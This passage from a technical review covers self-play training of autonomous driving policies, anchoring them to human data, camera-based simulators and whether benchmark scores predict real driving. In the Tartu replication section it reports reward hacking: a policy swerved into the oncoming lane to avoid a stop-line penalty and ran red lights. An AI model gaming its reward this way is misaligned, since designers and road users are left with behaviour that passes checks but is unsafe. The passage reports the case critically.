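Cornelisse and colleagues took the second route. Their reward is about as simple as possible: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a cloned policy τ, called the anchor, on a small set of recorded drives. They then froze it and trained the self-play policy π to minimise

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E₍o₎∼π [D_KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o))]

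D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a | o) log [τ(a | o) / π(a | o)]

Here θ is the parameters of π, L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, o is what a road user observes, and λ is 0.075. The average is over situations the self-play policy reaches, not just those in the recordings.

Suppose the anchor waits at a junction 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. A policy that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.2, which adds 0.24 to the loss. A policy that is equally likely to wait or go has a divergence of 0.19, which adds 0.014. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy almost rules out something the anchor often does. Where both choices are equally safe for the copies, even a small penalty can shift the policy towards the human choice.

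The policies practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The table shows results on 10,000 unseen scenes, in per cent. The policy controls all road users in the self-play tests, but only the car that made the recording in the replay tests. SMART is the behaviour model trained on the whole Waymo dataset and fine-tuned with CAT-K.

| Policy | Human driving | Self-play: collisions | Self-play: off-road | Replay: all collisions | Replay: at fault | Replay: off-road |
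|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1 | 53.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds and became less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph dropped from 23% (several dozen collisions) to 2% (about one).

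Total collisions fell much less, from 2.7% to 2.0%. A collision counts as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle is in front of the policy's car and the policy's car is moving towards it. If the policy's car pulls out and a replayed car hits it from the side, the collision doesn't count as the policy's fault, although the policy may have failed to yield. Collisions that weren't counted as the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. This may be because the policy with the anchor drives more slowly, which gives replayed cars more time to run into it.

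The policy with the anchor also left the road more often. At-fault collisions and road departures add up to 2.7% for pure self-play and 2.1% with the anchor (slightly less if some scenes had both), a much smaller improvement than the headline figure. Some of the extra departures may be errors in the data, since a policy that stays close to human paths may cross the same misplaced road edges as the human drivers. When Cornelisse and colleagues ran the recorded drives through the simulator, 0.8% counted as off-road, and 1.2% did when they restricted the controls to a finite set.

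SMART's off-road rate of 53.5% in self-play can hardly reflect bad driving, since the rate is 1.1% when SMART controls only the recording car. More training data reduced the single-car rate from 18.6% to 1.1% but barely changed the self-play rate, which was 55.8% with ten minutes of data.

SMART's off-road rate in self-play is probably high because it also controls the pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, imitating how they move in recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that 85% of recorded pedestrians, 36% of cyclists and 6% of vehicles other than the recording car are off the road at some point. A model that imitates pedestrians well will therefore have a high off-road rate, whereas the self-play policies lost a point whenever they crossed a road edge. This makes the self-play columns a poor basis for comparing SMART with the others.

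### How much human data is in the pinch?

The 30 minutes of driving come from 200 nine-second scenes, counting only the car that recorded each scene. Cornelisse and colleagues describe these drives as manual, though the dataset also contains autonomous driving that isn't labelled as such.

Self-play also needed far more scenes than these 200. Its maps, starting positions and goals came from 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. A policy trained with the same anchor but only ten practice scenes caused a collision in 14% of the replay tests. Maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than examples of good driving, but they contain information about human traffic, such as where people were heading and how closely they followed one another.

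The anchor drove poorly on its own, reaching its goal without a failure in only 37% of replay scenes. It seems to help by showing which actions are normal, while reinforcement learning determines which of them are safe. It also kept the policy from reaching the goal too quickly. PPO discounts later rewards, here by 1% per step, so reaching the goal in 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and reaching it in 64 steps is worth 0.53. Pure self-play took 38 steps on average, and self-play with the anchor took 64. With the anchor, the average distance ahead of or behind the human along the route fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres.

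The 30-minute policy lost its collision advantage over SMART on harder scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. The 30-minute policy caused collisions in 2.6% of runs on these scenes, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for pure self-play. Counting all collisions, SMART did slightly better (5.4% against 6.0%), but it reached its goals far less often, so the 30-minute policy is still the more capable driver.

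### Anchoring to a large model instead

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a much stronger anchor, a behaviour model trained on recordings and fine-tuned with CAT-K. This reference model π_ref sees the whole scene, while each self-play driver sees only its surroundings. The method adds a reward for actions that the reference model considers likely, and subtracts a penalty for diverging from it:

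r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s)

penalty = β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The two additions look similar but have different effects. On average, the extra reward is Σₐ π(a) log π_ref(a), which is highest when the policy always takes the single most likely action. If 60% of drivers go straight at a junction and 40% turn, the policy learns to go straight every time. The negative of the divergence is

−D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log π_ref(a) + H(π)

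where H is the entropy, or variety, of the policy's actions. This sum is highest when the policy goes straight 60% of the time and turns 40%, exactly as the drivers do.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, training with the task reward alone scored 0.70 on the Sim Agents realism metric. Adding the likelihood reward lowered the score to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead raised it to 0.73. The score rose to 0.74 when they kept the KL penalty but removed the reward for reaching the goal.

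Chang and colleagues also measure the divergence in the opposite direction from Cornelisse and colleagues. In the example where the anchor waits 80% of the time, a policy that waits 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.18 in Chang and colleagues' direction and 0.43 in the other. Chang and colleagues' direction more readily lets a policy settle on one of several human behaviors, while the other penalizes it more strongly for making any of them rare. Neither group compared the two directions.

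In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741 on realism, against 0.710 for pure self-play and 0.766 for the CAT-K model. It has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as CAT-K, and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast. The quality of the reference model used as an anchor mattered surprisingly little. A small one that scored only 0.636 still produced self-play drivers that scored 0.732, which fits the finding that 30 minutes of data can be enough.

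Chang and colleagues also tested 38 planners in traffic made up of these drivers. The planners' scores matched their scores in replayed traffic less closely than when the CAT-K model drove the other cars. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers react more realistically, but unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement.

*TerraZero* rejects human anchors because they tie self-play to recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore. This is a drawback if the aim is to drive better than people do, but it matters less if the car has to be predictable to people. Policies trained with anchors have also, so far, been able to drive much better than the anchors themselves.

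### The Tartu replication

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like GIGAFLOW for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they want to run it on a real car. They trained a Transformer and a simpler Deep Sets network in PufferDrive, using a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes and randomised reward weights. Each network trained for eight to ten days on one GPU.

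| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision (%) | 4.32 | 2.20 | 0.43 |
| Waymax, combined score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The gap is very large on CARLA and moderate on Waymax. The replication shows that the general method doesn't reliably give GIGAFLOW's results at a smaller scale. It doesn't refute those results, because too much differed between the two projects. The Tartu networks are a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's. The Transformer was trained on 57 years of simulated driving and the Deep Sets network on 630, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. Neither Tartu network was trained on CARLA's maps.

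Many of the lost points on CARLA come from red lights. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's violations and attributed about 84% to a difference between the training rules and CARLA's. In training, the car lost points if it touched a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line in time but hadn't fully entered the junction when the light changed, which the policy had never had a reason to avoid.

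The other 16% were reward hacking, in which a policy earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The stop line covers only the lane entering the junction. The policy had learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, driving around the line and continuing through the red light. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red. They can't explain why GIGAFLOW has so few violations, since they believe its lights and penalties worked in much the same way.

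The policies also relied too much on other drivers. In some CARLA scenes, the car pulled out to pass a slower vehicle in front of an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but then neither gave way and the road stayed blocked. During training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1, although such drivers appear in only 19% of random pairs. The second driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to avoid a careless one. The car had learned to drive in traffic where most other drivers would help it avoid a collision.

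### Who gives way?

Priority tests by Sisask and colleagues in Tartu come closest to showing that self-play can produce a convention unlike that of human drivers. In 63 scenes, two copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout on paths that would collide, one on the main road and one on a side road where it should give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the team hid the line where the side-road car should yield, the order changed in only one scene. The copies had found a way to settle who goes first, apparently without using the line that tells human drivers to yield.

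This policy would get a perfect score on a collision count, but a human on the main road would expect its car to wait and might not brake in time if it pulled out. The policy was more reliable at choosing lanes. It moved into the correct lane before a turn in 127 of 128 scenes, probably because being in the wrong lane makes the turn harder regardless of what other drivers expect. Its behavior around pedestrians was inconsistent. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing, and when a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove past in front of them in 15% of scenes.

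Replayed traffic partly tests whether a policy can drive by human conventions, because the recorded drivers followed them. However, a policy can learn to do well with replayed cars in particular. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained among replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay scenes, fewer than any of their self-play policies. When copies of the policy controlled all the cars, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. The policy with the lowest collision rate in replay is therefore not necessarily the one that copes best with drivers who react.

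No person drove any of the other cars in these studies. Some were driven by copies of the policy, which react according to its own conventions. Others replayed recorded human driving, which follows human conventions but doesn't react, or used the Intelligent Driver Model, which reacts by a formula. Self-play experiments can show that a policy learns to merge, wait and avoid careless drivers without being shown how, and that a small amount of human data makes it drive more like people. To find out whether people would understand the car's behavior and respond safely, researchers would have to let them drive in the same simulation or test the car on the road.

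A real car also has less information than these policies do. The simulator directly gives them the positions and speeds of nearby road users, which very few on-board sensors could supply, as *Pictura* (2026) notes. *Pictura* therefore uses self-play with simple rendered images, as do Rowe and colleagues. Sisask and colleagues expect to add hidden objects and detection errors to their training before a policy drives in Tartu.

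## Closed-loop training for drivers that see through cameras

A policy that drives from camera images has to infer the positions and speeds of other road users from pixels, and it can't see a cyclist hidden behind a van. Using images also makes closed-loop training harder. The simulator has to render new images at every step, because the view changes as soon as the car departs from the recorded drive. Networks that process images are usually larger, so each decision and update takes longer. Perception errors can also compound. If the policy misjudges its distance from the kerb, it steers wrongly, and its next images come from a position it may misjudge even more.

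### Three ways to make the images

A simulator can rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions. The usual method, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until views of the cloud match the recorded images. The simulator then renders the cloud from wherever the policy has driven. HUGSIM, an academic simulator, and AlpaSim, an open one from the chip company NVIDIA, both use this method. Their images look realistic near the recorded route but get worse farther away, where the car's cameras recorded too little. Each AlpaSim scene takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA's guide to training in the simulator. The company's 10-billion-parameter driving model is too large to train on one GPU.

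A generative world model is a network that produces the next sensor images from earlier ones and the car's actions. It can show roads and events that no car has recorded, but its errors can build up because each new image depends on previously generated ones. Carmakers now combine generative models with reconstructed streets. XPeng's *X-World 1.6* (2026) and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) both generate video for up to seven cameras and can use reconstructions to keep the surroundings consistent.

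Simplified rendering gives up realism for speed by drawing road users as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, seen from the car's cameras. Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel, a simulator of this kind, on top of PufferDrive. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU, and its renderer is about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM's. The renderer in *Pictura* is 1.4 to 4.1 times as fast as Gigapixel's on the same type of GPU.

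| Images | Simulators | Speed | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from recordings | HUGSIM, AlpaSim | HUGSIM renders about 1,000 times more slowly than Gigapixel | Realistic streets near the recorded route |
| Generated by a world model | Waymo's, XPeng's and Xiaomi's models | Real time for some models | Realistic-looking streets, including events nobody recorded |
| Simplified | Gigapixel, Pictura | 50,000 (Gigapixel) and up to 500,000 (Pictura) agent steps per second | Boxes, lanes and traffic lights, without debris or weather |

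How fast a simulator runs restricts which training methods are practical. In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 5 million hours of simulated driving with simplified images. A world model running in real time would need about 570 years to generate that much driving for one car.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its world model in February 2026. The company adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation through the car's driving actions, the layout of the scene (roads, traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users) or written instructions, for example to change the weather. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have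 recorded.

Waymo's simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The company also simulates alternative versions of real drives, for instance to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. According to Waymo, the model's images stay realistic on these new routes, while images rendered from Gaussian splats become visibly flawed.

The announcement contains no measurements to support this. Waymo hasn't published the model's size, how closely its output matches real sensor data, or whether the company's cars behave the same way in generated scenes as in real ones. Waymo says one version runs in real time but gives no figures. The missing checks matter most for rare events, since there are few recordings to compare the generated scenes with. A further problem with the alternative drives is that the result depends on how the model makes the other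 driver react.

### Gigapixel: learning on boxes, then learning to see

Even with fast rendering, reinforcement learning from images takes a lot of computation, because a large network has to process every image. Rowe and colleagues avoid most of this cost by training in three stages:

1. A small teacher with 2.7 million parameters learns by self-play from boxes and maps, following GIGAFLOW's method. It practises for 25 billion steps.
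2. A camera policy drives all the vehicles in Gigapixel's simplified images. From each situation it reaches, a copy of the simulator lets the teacher drive on for a short time. The camera policy then learns to plan the teacher's path, as in DAgger. This stage takes 150 million steps.
3. The camera policy learns to read real photographs. For each photograph, the program makes a matching drawing from the labelled boxes and map. It then trains the vision part of the network to produce the same internal values for the photograph as for the drawing. The part that plans the path stays frozen.

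In a test with a smaller network, learning from the teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning to reach a given score. But the teacher may brake for a cyclist the cameras can't see, and the camera policy then has to copy the braking even though nothing in its input explains it.

Rowe and colleagues tested two versions of a planner called DrivoR in HUGSIM and compared them with the same planners trained on human paths. HUGSIM's score, given here out of 100, combines making progress along the route, avoiding collisions and near misses, and staying on the drivable area.

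| Planner | Trained on human paths | Trained in Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes one path | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| Proposes 64 paths and picks one | 35.7 | 38.5 |

The first gain is large, but the second could be due to chance. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty of a single HUGSIM run at about three points. The stronger planner also scored 38.1 when simulated recoveries were added to its training on human paths, so imitation with these extra examples did almost as well as Gigapixel.

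In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the stronger planner scored 21.6 after training in Gigapixel, compared with 32.5 after training on human paths. Rowe and colleagues found that the Gigapixel version yielded to the aggressive cars and often got stuck, while the version trained on human paths drove fast enough to get away. Over the whole test, the version trained on human paths collided at an average of 5.3 m/s, and the Gigapixel version at 2.0 m/s. Its lower score in the hardest scenes may therefore come partly from more careful driving.

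The third training stage depends heavily on matching the internal values. When Rowe and colleagues left out this matching, the single-path planner's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5. Letting the camera policy drive every vehicle in the second stage, instead of just one, had a smaller effect, raising the score from 30.1 to 33.2.

None of these policies imitated a human driver's path, but their training still used human data. The scenes came from nuPlan's recordings, and the pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements.

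### Practising on simplified images from the start

Yin and colleagues, at the car parts supplier Valeo, train a policy by self-play directly from simplified camera images, as *Pictura* does, without a teacher that takes bounding boxes as input. The policy therefore never comes to depend on anything a camera can't see. To keep the computation manageable, they use images of only 96 by 54 pixels and a network with fewer than five million parameters.

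To move the policy to realistic images, they replace the part that reads the drawings with a larger, pretrained image network. The driving part stays frozen. The new network trains on pairs of a realistic image and a matching drawing, and minimises

L = L_latent + L_KL + L_value

The first term measures how much the two images differ in the internal values they produce, the second in the action probabilities, and the third in the critic's estimates of the return. The first term matters most, since removing it lowered the AlpaSim score by 15.9 points out of 100. This stage needed only 25 hours of camera views, which were rendered from reconstructed scenes.

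The resulting policy scored 54.1 on the 345 HUGSIM scenes used to test Gigapixel. The best Gigapixel policy scored 38.5, and DriveZero, which also learns from a teacher with access to the simulator's state, scored 46.6.

To test whether training on images made the difference, Yin and colleagues trained a second policy on boxes and then moved it to realistic images by the same procedure. Before the move, the two policies drove about equally well. Afterwards, the image-trained policy kept 97% of its HUGSIM score, while the box-trained policy kept 75%. In AlpaSim, the figures were 95% and 66%, respectively.

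However, *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a camera policy that keeps about 97.5% of its box-reading teacher's HUGSIM score. Starting from boxes therefore doesn't have to lower the score much, and the loss in the other experiment may be partly due to a procedure that suited images better. The two papers' scores can't safely be compared directly. UniAD, an imitation planner tested in both, scored 24 in *TerraTransfer++* and 39 in *ARGUS*, although both scores appear to measure the path the car actually drove.

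### CLEAR: reinforcement learning as a correction

*CLEAR*, from Qualcomm, starts with a much larger pretrained model. Its researchers first trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to imitate expert driving. They used 3.1 million examples. At each step, this model proposes a path and a speed, and the reinforcement learning policy adjusts them:

yᵢ = clip(ŷᵢ + Δyᵢ) for i = 1, …, 4

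v = clip(v̂ + Δv)

Here ŷᵢ is the path's proposed sideways position at each of four fixed distances ahead, v̂ is the proposed speed, and Δyᵢ and Δv are the corrections. The clip function keeps the results within set limits. Suppose the model proposes driving straight on at 8 m/s towards a parked lorry, so every ŷᵢ is zero. Correcting the path by 0.3, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5 metres and the speed by −2 m/s would take the car around the lorry at 6 m/s. A conventional controller turns the adjusted path into steering, acceleration and braking. With no corrections, the car drives as the pretrained model proposed, so the policy doesn't have to learn driving from scratch.

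PPO trains the corrections with a reward of the same form as CaRL's, while the vision and language networks stay frozen. Training takes place in CARLA, which renders images with a game engine. Each copy of CARLA needs about 6 gigabytes of GPU memory and often crashes, so the team ran 64 copies on 32 older GPUs and the policy on eight newer ones. Training on 100 million samples took about six days, at roughly 190 samples per second.

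The table compares SimLingo, a published imitation model, with a version of CLEAR that uses the same vision-language network. Both benchmarks use CARLA.

| Test | SimLingo, imitation only | CLEAR, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| longest6 v2, driving score | 13.1 | 37.4 |
| longest6 v2, successful routes (%) | 0 | 25 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Bench2Drive, successful routes (%) | 67.3 | 68.2 |
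| Bench2Drive, giving way (%) | 53.3 | 69.0 |
| Bench2Drive, traffic signs (%) | 82.5 | 67.9 |

With a newer vision-language network, reinforcement learning raised the longest6 score from 18.4 to 39.9, and the Bench2Drive score was 86.8.

Nearly all of the improvement is on longest6, where routes are one to two kilometres long. Bench2Drive's routes average 150 metres, which gives small errors less time to build up. The difference between the benchmarks therefore fits the theory of compounding errors, although longest6 also has several dangerous situations per route, which could also explain it. Longest6 has only 36 routes, so 25% is just nine of them. On Bench2Drive, the total barely changed, but the policy's driving changed a lot. It got better at giving way and overtaking but worse at traffic signs and emergency braking.

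### The AlpaSim challenge

In 2026, NVIDIA and two partners held a public contest in AlpaSim. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes two tracks, one with scenes from nine countries and the other based on nuPlan. The organisers ranked entries on private scenes. In October, they fixed a fault that had wrongly failed some cars for straying from the route, and rescored the existing entries.

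As Gao and colleagues explain, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from the route corridor. Otherwise, it scores

min(p / 0.8, 1)

where p is the progress ratio. A car that gets 60% as far as the human scores 0.75, and one that gets at least 80% as far scores 1. The other road users replay their recorded movements.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry whose last training stage was reinforcement learning. Its planner chooses among 8,192 stored four-second paths, taken mostly from recorded driving. A filter lowers the scores of paths that would leave the road or hit a detected object within a second, and the planner picks the highest-scoring path from the rest.

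The team first trained this planner on recordings and simulated scores for the stored paths. They then froze its 48.3 million parameters and added 0.54 million adapter weights, about 1% as many. The adapters replace a frozen weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices that training can change. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W holds a million weights, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 16,000 between them.

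Lim and colleagues trained the adapters with PPO, using a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 to keep the probabilities of the 256 leading paths close to those of the frozen policy. They used the challenge's 1,761 training scenes, though they give a count of 2,202 for the first stage in their appendix. For the second stage, they kept only the 894 scenes where the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The whole run took 34.5 hours on eight powerful GPUs and covered about 940,000 decisions, or fewer than eight per second.

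Lim and colleagues give no score from before or after reinforcement learning, so *AXE* provides no evidence on whether this training improved the driving. They do note an important limitation, which is that the car can run red lights because the labels used to train the planner don't include traffic lights.

*Lao Siji*, which came third on the track with scenes from nine countries, does provide a comparison, but for a method like DAgger rather than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system already used on real roads. They let it drive in AlpaSim, calculated paths back to the right position in the lane, and trained 5% of its parameters on these corrections. On 433 scenes, it scored 76.6 out of 100 after training on recordings and 90.8 after this closed-loop training. Without its rule-based speed control, the scores were 46.6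 and 78.5. The team also used these scenes to choose their settings, so the scores may be slightly too high, but such a large gain is very unlikely to be chance.

The improvement was in steering. The number of scenes where the car left the road or the route fell from 56 to 16, while front collisions stayed at about 15. The corrections never included slowing down, so this training could not directly teach the car to brake.

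Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to use images that take so much compute to render. *OPTED* (2026) also trained camera policies on a teacher's corrections in AlpaSim. It reports results on a par with reinforcement learning using a fraction of the compute, because the teacher itself trains without images.

### Red lights and replayed cars

AlpaSim's scoring program ignores traffic lights, so a high score doesn't show that a car stops at red. Yin and colleagues adapted their policy to realistic images using reconstructed scenes that had no record of the lights' colours, so the matching drawings showed every light unlit. A policy could therefore rank highly in the challenge without learning to read a traffic light in a realistic image.

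Replayed traffic also affects the scores. After self-play alone, the policy in *ARGUS* scored 61 in AlpaSim while driving from simplified images. Another 342 million training steps, mostly among replayed cars, raised the score to 89. Yin and colleagues attribute the low first score to the lack of highway speeds in self-play and to replayed cars hitting the policy's car from behind when it braked cautiously. Learning to drive on highways is useful on real roads, but learning to brake less because the car behind can't react may be harmful. The policy's HUGSIM score fell from 76 to 71 during the same training.

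A policy can also improve just by getting used to a simulator's images. Four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim scored zero in at least half of the scenes that Gao and colleagues tested. Some of those failures may have come from unfamiliar images, not poor planning. If a policy does better on new scenes after training in the same simulator, that is good evidence that it will fail less often there, but it doesn't show whether the policy drives better or only interprets the images better.

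The policy in *ARGUS* learned to interpret realistic images only from scenes reconstructed with AlpaSim's methods, but it still beat the other camera planners in a second simulator, HUGSIM, so its skill isn't tied to one simulator. However, HUGSIM's images also come from Gaussian splatting and may share some of the same flaws. Yin and colleagues write that testing on data from deployed cameras "remains open".

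## Do simulation scores predict driving?

Developers use test scores to decide which policy to put on the road. Open-loop scores are a good guide only if better scores predict better closed-loop driving in simulation, better simulated driving predicts better driving on real streets, and better everyday driving predicts fewer serious crashes. Researchers have often compared open-loop with closed-loop scores but have published much less on whether either predicts what happens on real streets.

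### The planner that ignored other cars

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners in both open loop and closed loop on 1,118 nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second plans match the human driver's positions and headings. The closed-loop score is nuPlan's usual combination of collisions, progress, comfort and other measures. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

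They built two simple planners for the comparison. PDM-Open is a small network that predicts the car's path from the centre line of its route and its own last two seconds of motion. It receives no information about other road users. PDM-Closed has no learned parts and works as follows:

1. It finds the centre line of the route and assumes that all other road users will keep their speed and direction.
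2. It makes 15 candidate plans with the Intelligent Driver Model, using five target speeds and three positions: on the centre line or a metre to either side.
3. It simulates each plan for four seconds and scores it by rules much like nuPlan's own.
4. It follows the best plan, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
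|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and a network) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it would drive straight into a stopped car. Without the hybrid, the rank correlation between the open-loop scores and the scores in reactive traffic is −0.77. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.)

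In one scene, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human and got a low open-loop score, but it stayed on the road throughout. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it controlled the car, its small errors accumulated and it left the road.

The hybrid planner is the clearest evidence that open-loop scores can fail to predict driving. It uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds, and a network corrects the rest. Because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When the network corrected the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the score in reactive traffic fell to 58. An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

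PDM-Closed had an advantage in this test because it chose plans by nearly the same rules that determined its score and received the exact position of every car. Karnchanachari and colleagues also point out that nuPlan's reactive cars follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which may favour planners based on it. That can't be the main reason for its lead, because PDM-Closed also beat the best learned planner in replayed traffic, by 20 points. Learned planners have since nearly caught up, with CaRL less than two points behind.

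### Comparing designs and enlarging one

In Waymo's scaling study, by contrast, open-loop and closed-loop results improved together as the models grew. Both findings can be true. A planner's distance from the human path depends on how well it handles traffic and on whether it chooses the same lane and speed as the human when several would be fine. Designs differ a great deal in how closely they copy such choices. Enlarging a single design changes that tendency less, and most of the improvement comes from handling traffic better.

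Suppose a small and a large version of a learned planner score 80 and 85 in open loop, and 50 and 55 in closed loop. Two versions of a rule-based planner score 40 and 45 in open loop, and 85 and 90 in closed loop. Within each design, the version with the higher open-loop score also drives better. But the large learned planner, which has the highest open-loop score of the four, drives much worse than either rule-based version.

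Baniodeh and colleagues explain the disagreement similarly. Earlier studies compared planners that differed in architecture, size and training objective, while theirs changed only the scale. Their result, which comes from a single company, supports using open-loop error to track progress within one family of models, but not to rank competing designs.

Some open-loop measures can mislead even within one design. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of its planner, saved at different points in training. Versions with better open-loop scores for overall quality and progress tended to drive better in closed loop, but versions with better open-loop scores for avoiding collisions tended to drive worse. The paper suggests this may be because the other cars in its open-loop scoring did not react.

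### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise that avoids both the comparison with the human path and the cost of rendering new images. The policy receives real camera images and, if it uses them, lidar data. It also gets the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It plans once, for four seconds. The program then moves the car along that plan with a controller and a vehicle model, while the other road users replay their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

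NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

where NC is 0 for an at-fault collision with another road user (0.5 for a static object), and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress relative to what PDM-Closed could safely achieve, TTC is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C is comfort. A plan with a progress score of 0.8 and no other fault gets 11/12, or 0.92. A plan that hits a cyclist gets 0, however close it is to the human's path.

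The choice of scenes affects scores as much as the formula does. On unfiltered data, a trivial planner that kept the car's speed and direction constant scored 79 out of 100, and the human drivers scored 91. The researchers removed scenes where this planner did well or where the recorded human drive scored badly. On the remaining scenes, the trivial planner scored about 21 and the humans 95. A network given only the car's own motion and the instruction scored 66, compared with about 84 for networks that used cameras. Ignoring other traffic therefore lowers a planner's score far more here than in the older open-loop tests.

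To check NAVSIM's score, the researchers ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan. NAVSIM's score correlated better with the closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this agreement arises because NAVSIM's formula is a simplified version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. But a policy tested in NAVSIM never has to recover from its own mistakes, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test.

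### Adding a second look

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), and it is now part of NAVSIM v2. Before testing any policy, they use Gaussian splatting to render images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side, and five metres apart along the road. The policy plans once from the real images and once from the images rendered at each position.

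The positions closest to where its first plan ended count most. A position at distance d from that point has the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

with σ² = 0.1 by default. Suppose two positions are 0.2 and 0.5 metres away. Their weights are 0.82 and 0.29, or 74% and 26% of the total. If the policy scores 0.9 from the nearer position and 0.4 from the other, its second-stage score is 0.77. Multiplying by a first-stage score of 0.95 gives a final score of 0.73. The policy therefore loses points if it can't recover from a small error, although the program never has to render new images during the test.

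Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. It also needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment. However, the planners ranged from constant-acceleration planners to PDM-Closed, and a test can separate such extremes without ranking the best planners correctly. All 83 worked from boxes and maps, as nuPlan requires, so the correlation doesn't show how camera policies respond to the rendered images.

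*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for camera-based planners. Eight methods had scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90, with a rough 95% range of 0.55 to 0.98 because there were only eight methods.

A method's distance from the human path did not reliably predict its driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven methods. The values in their table give −0.14, but neither figure differs reliably from zero.

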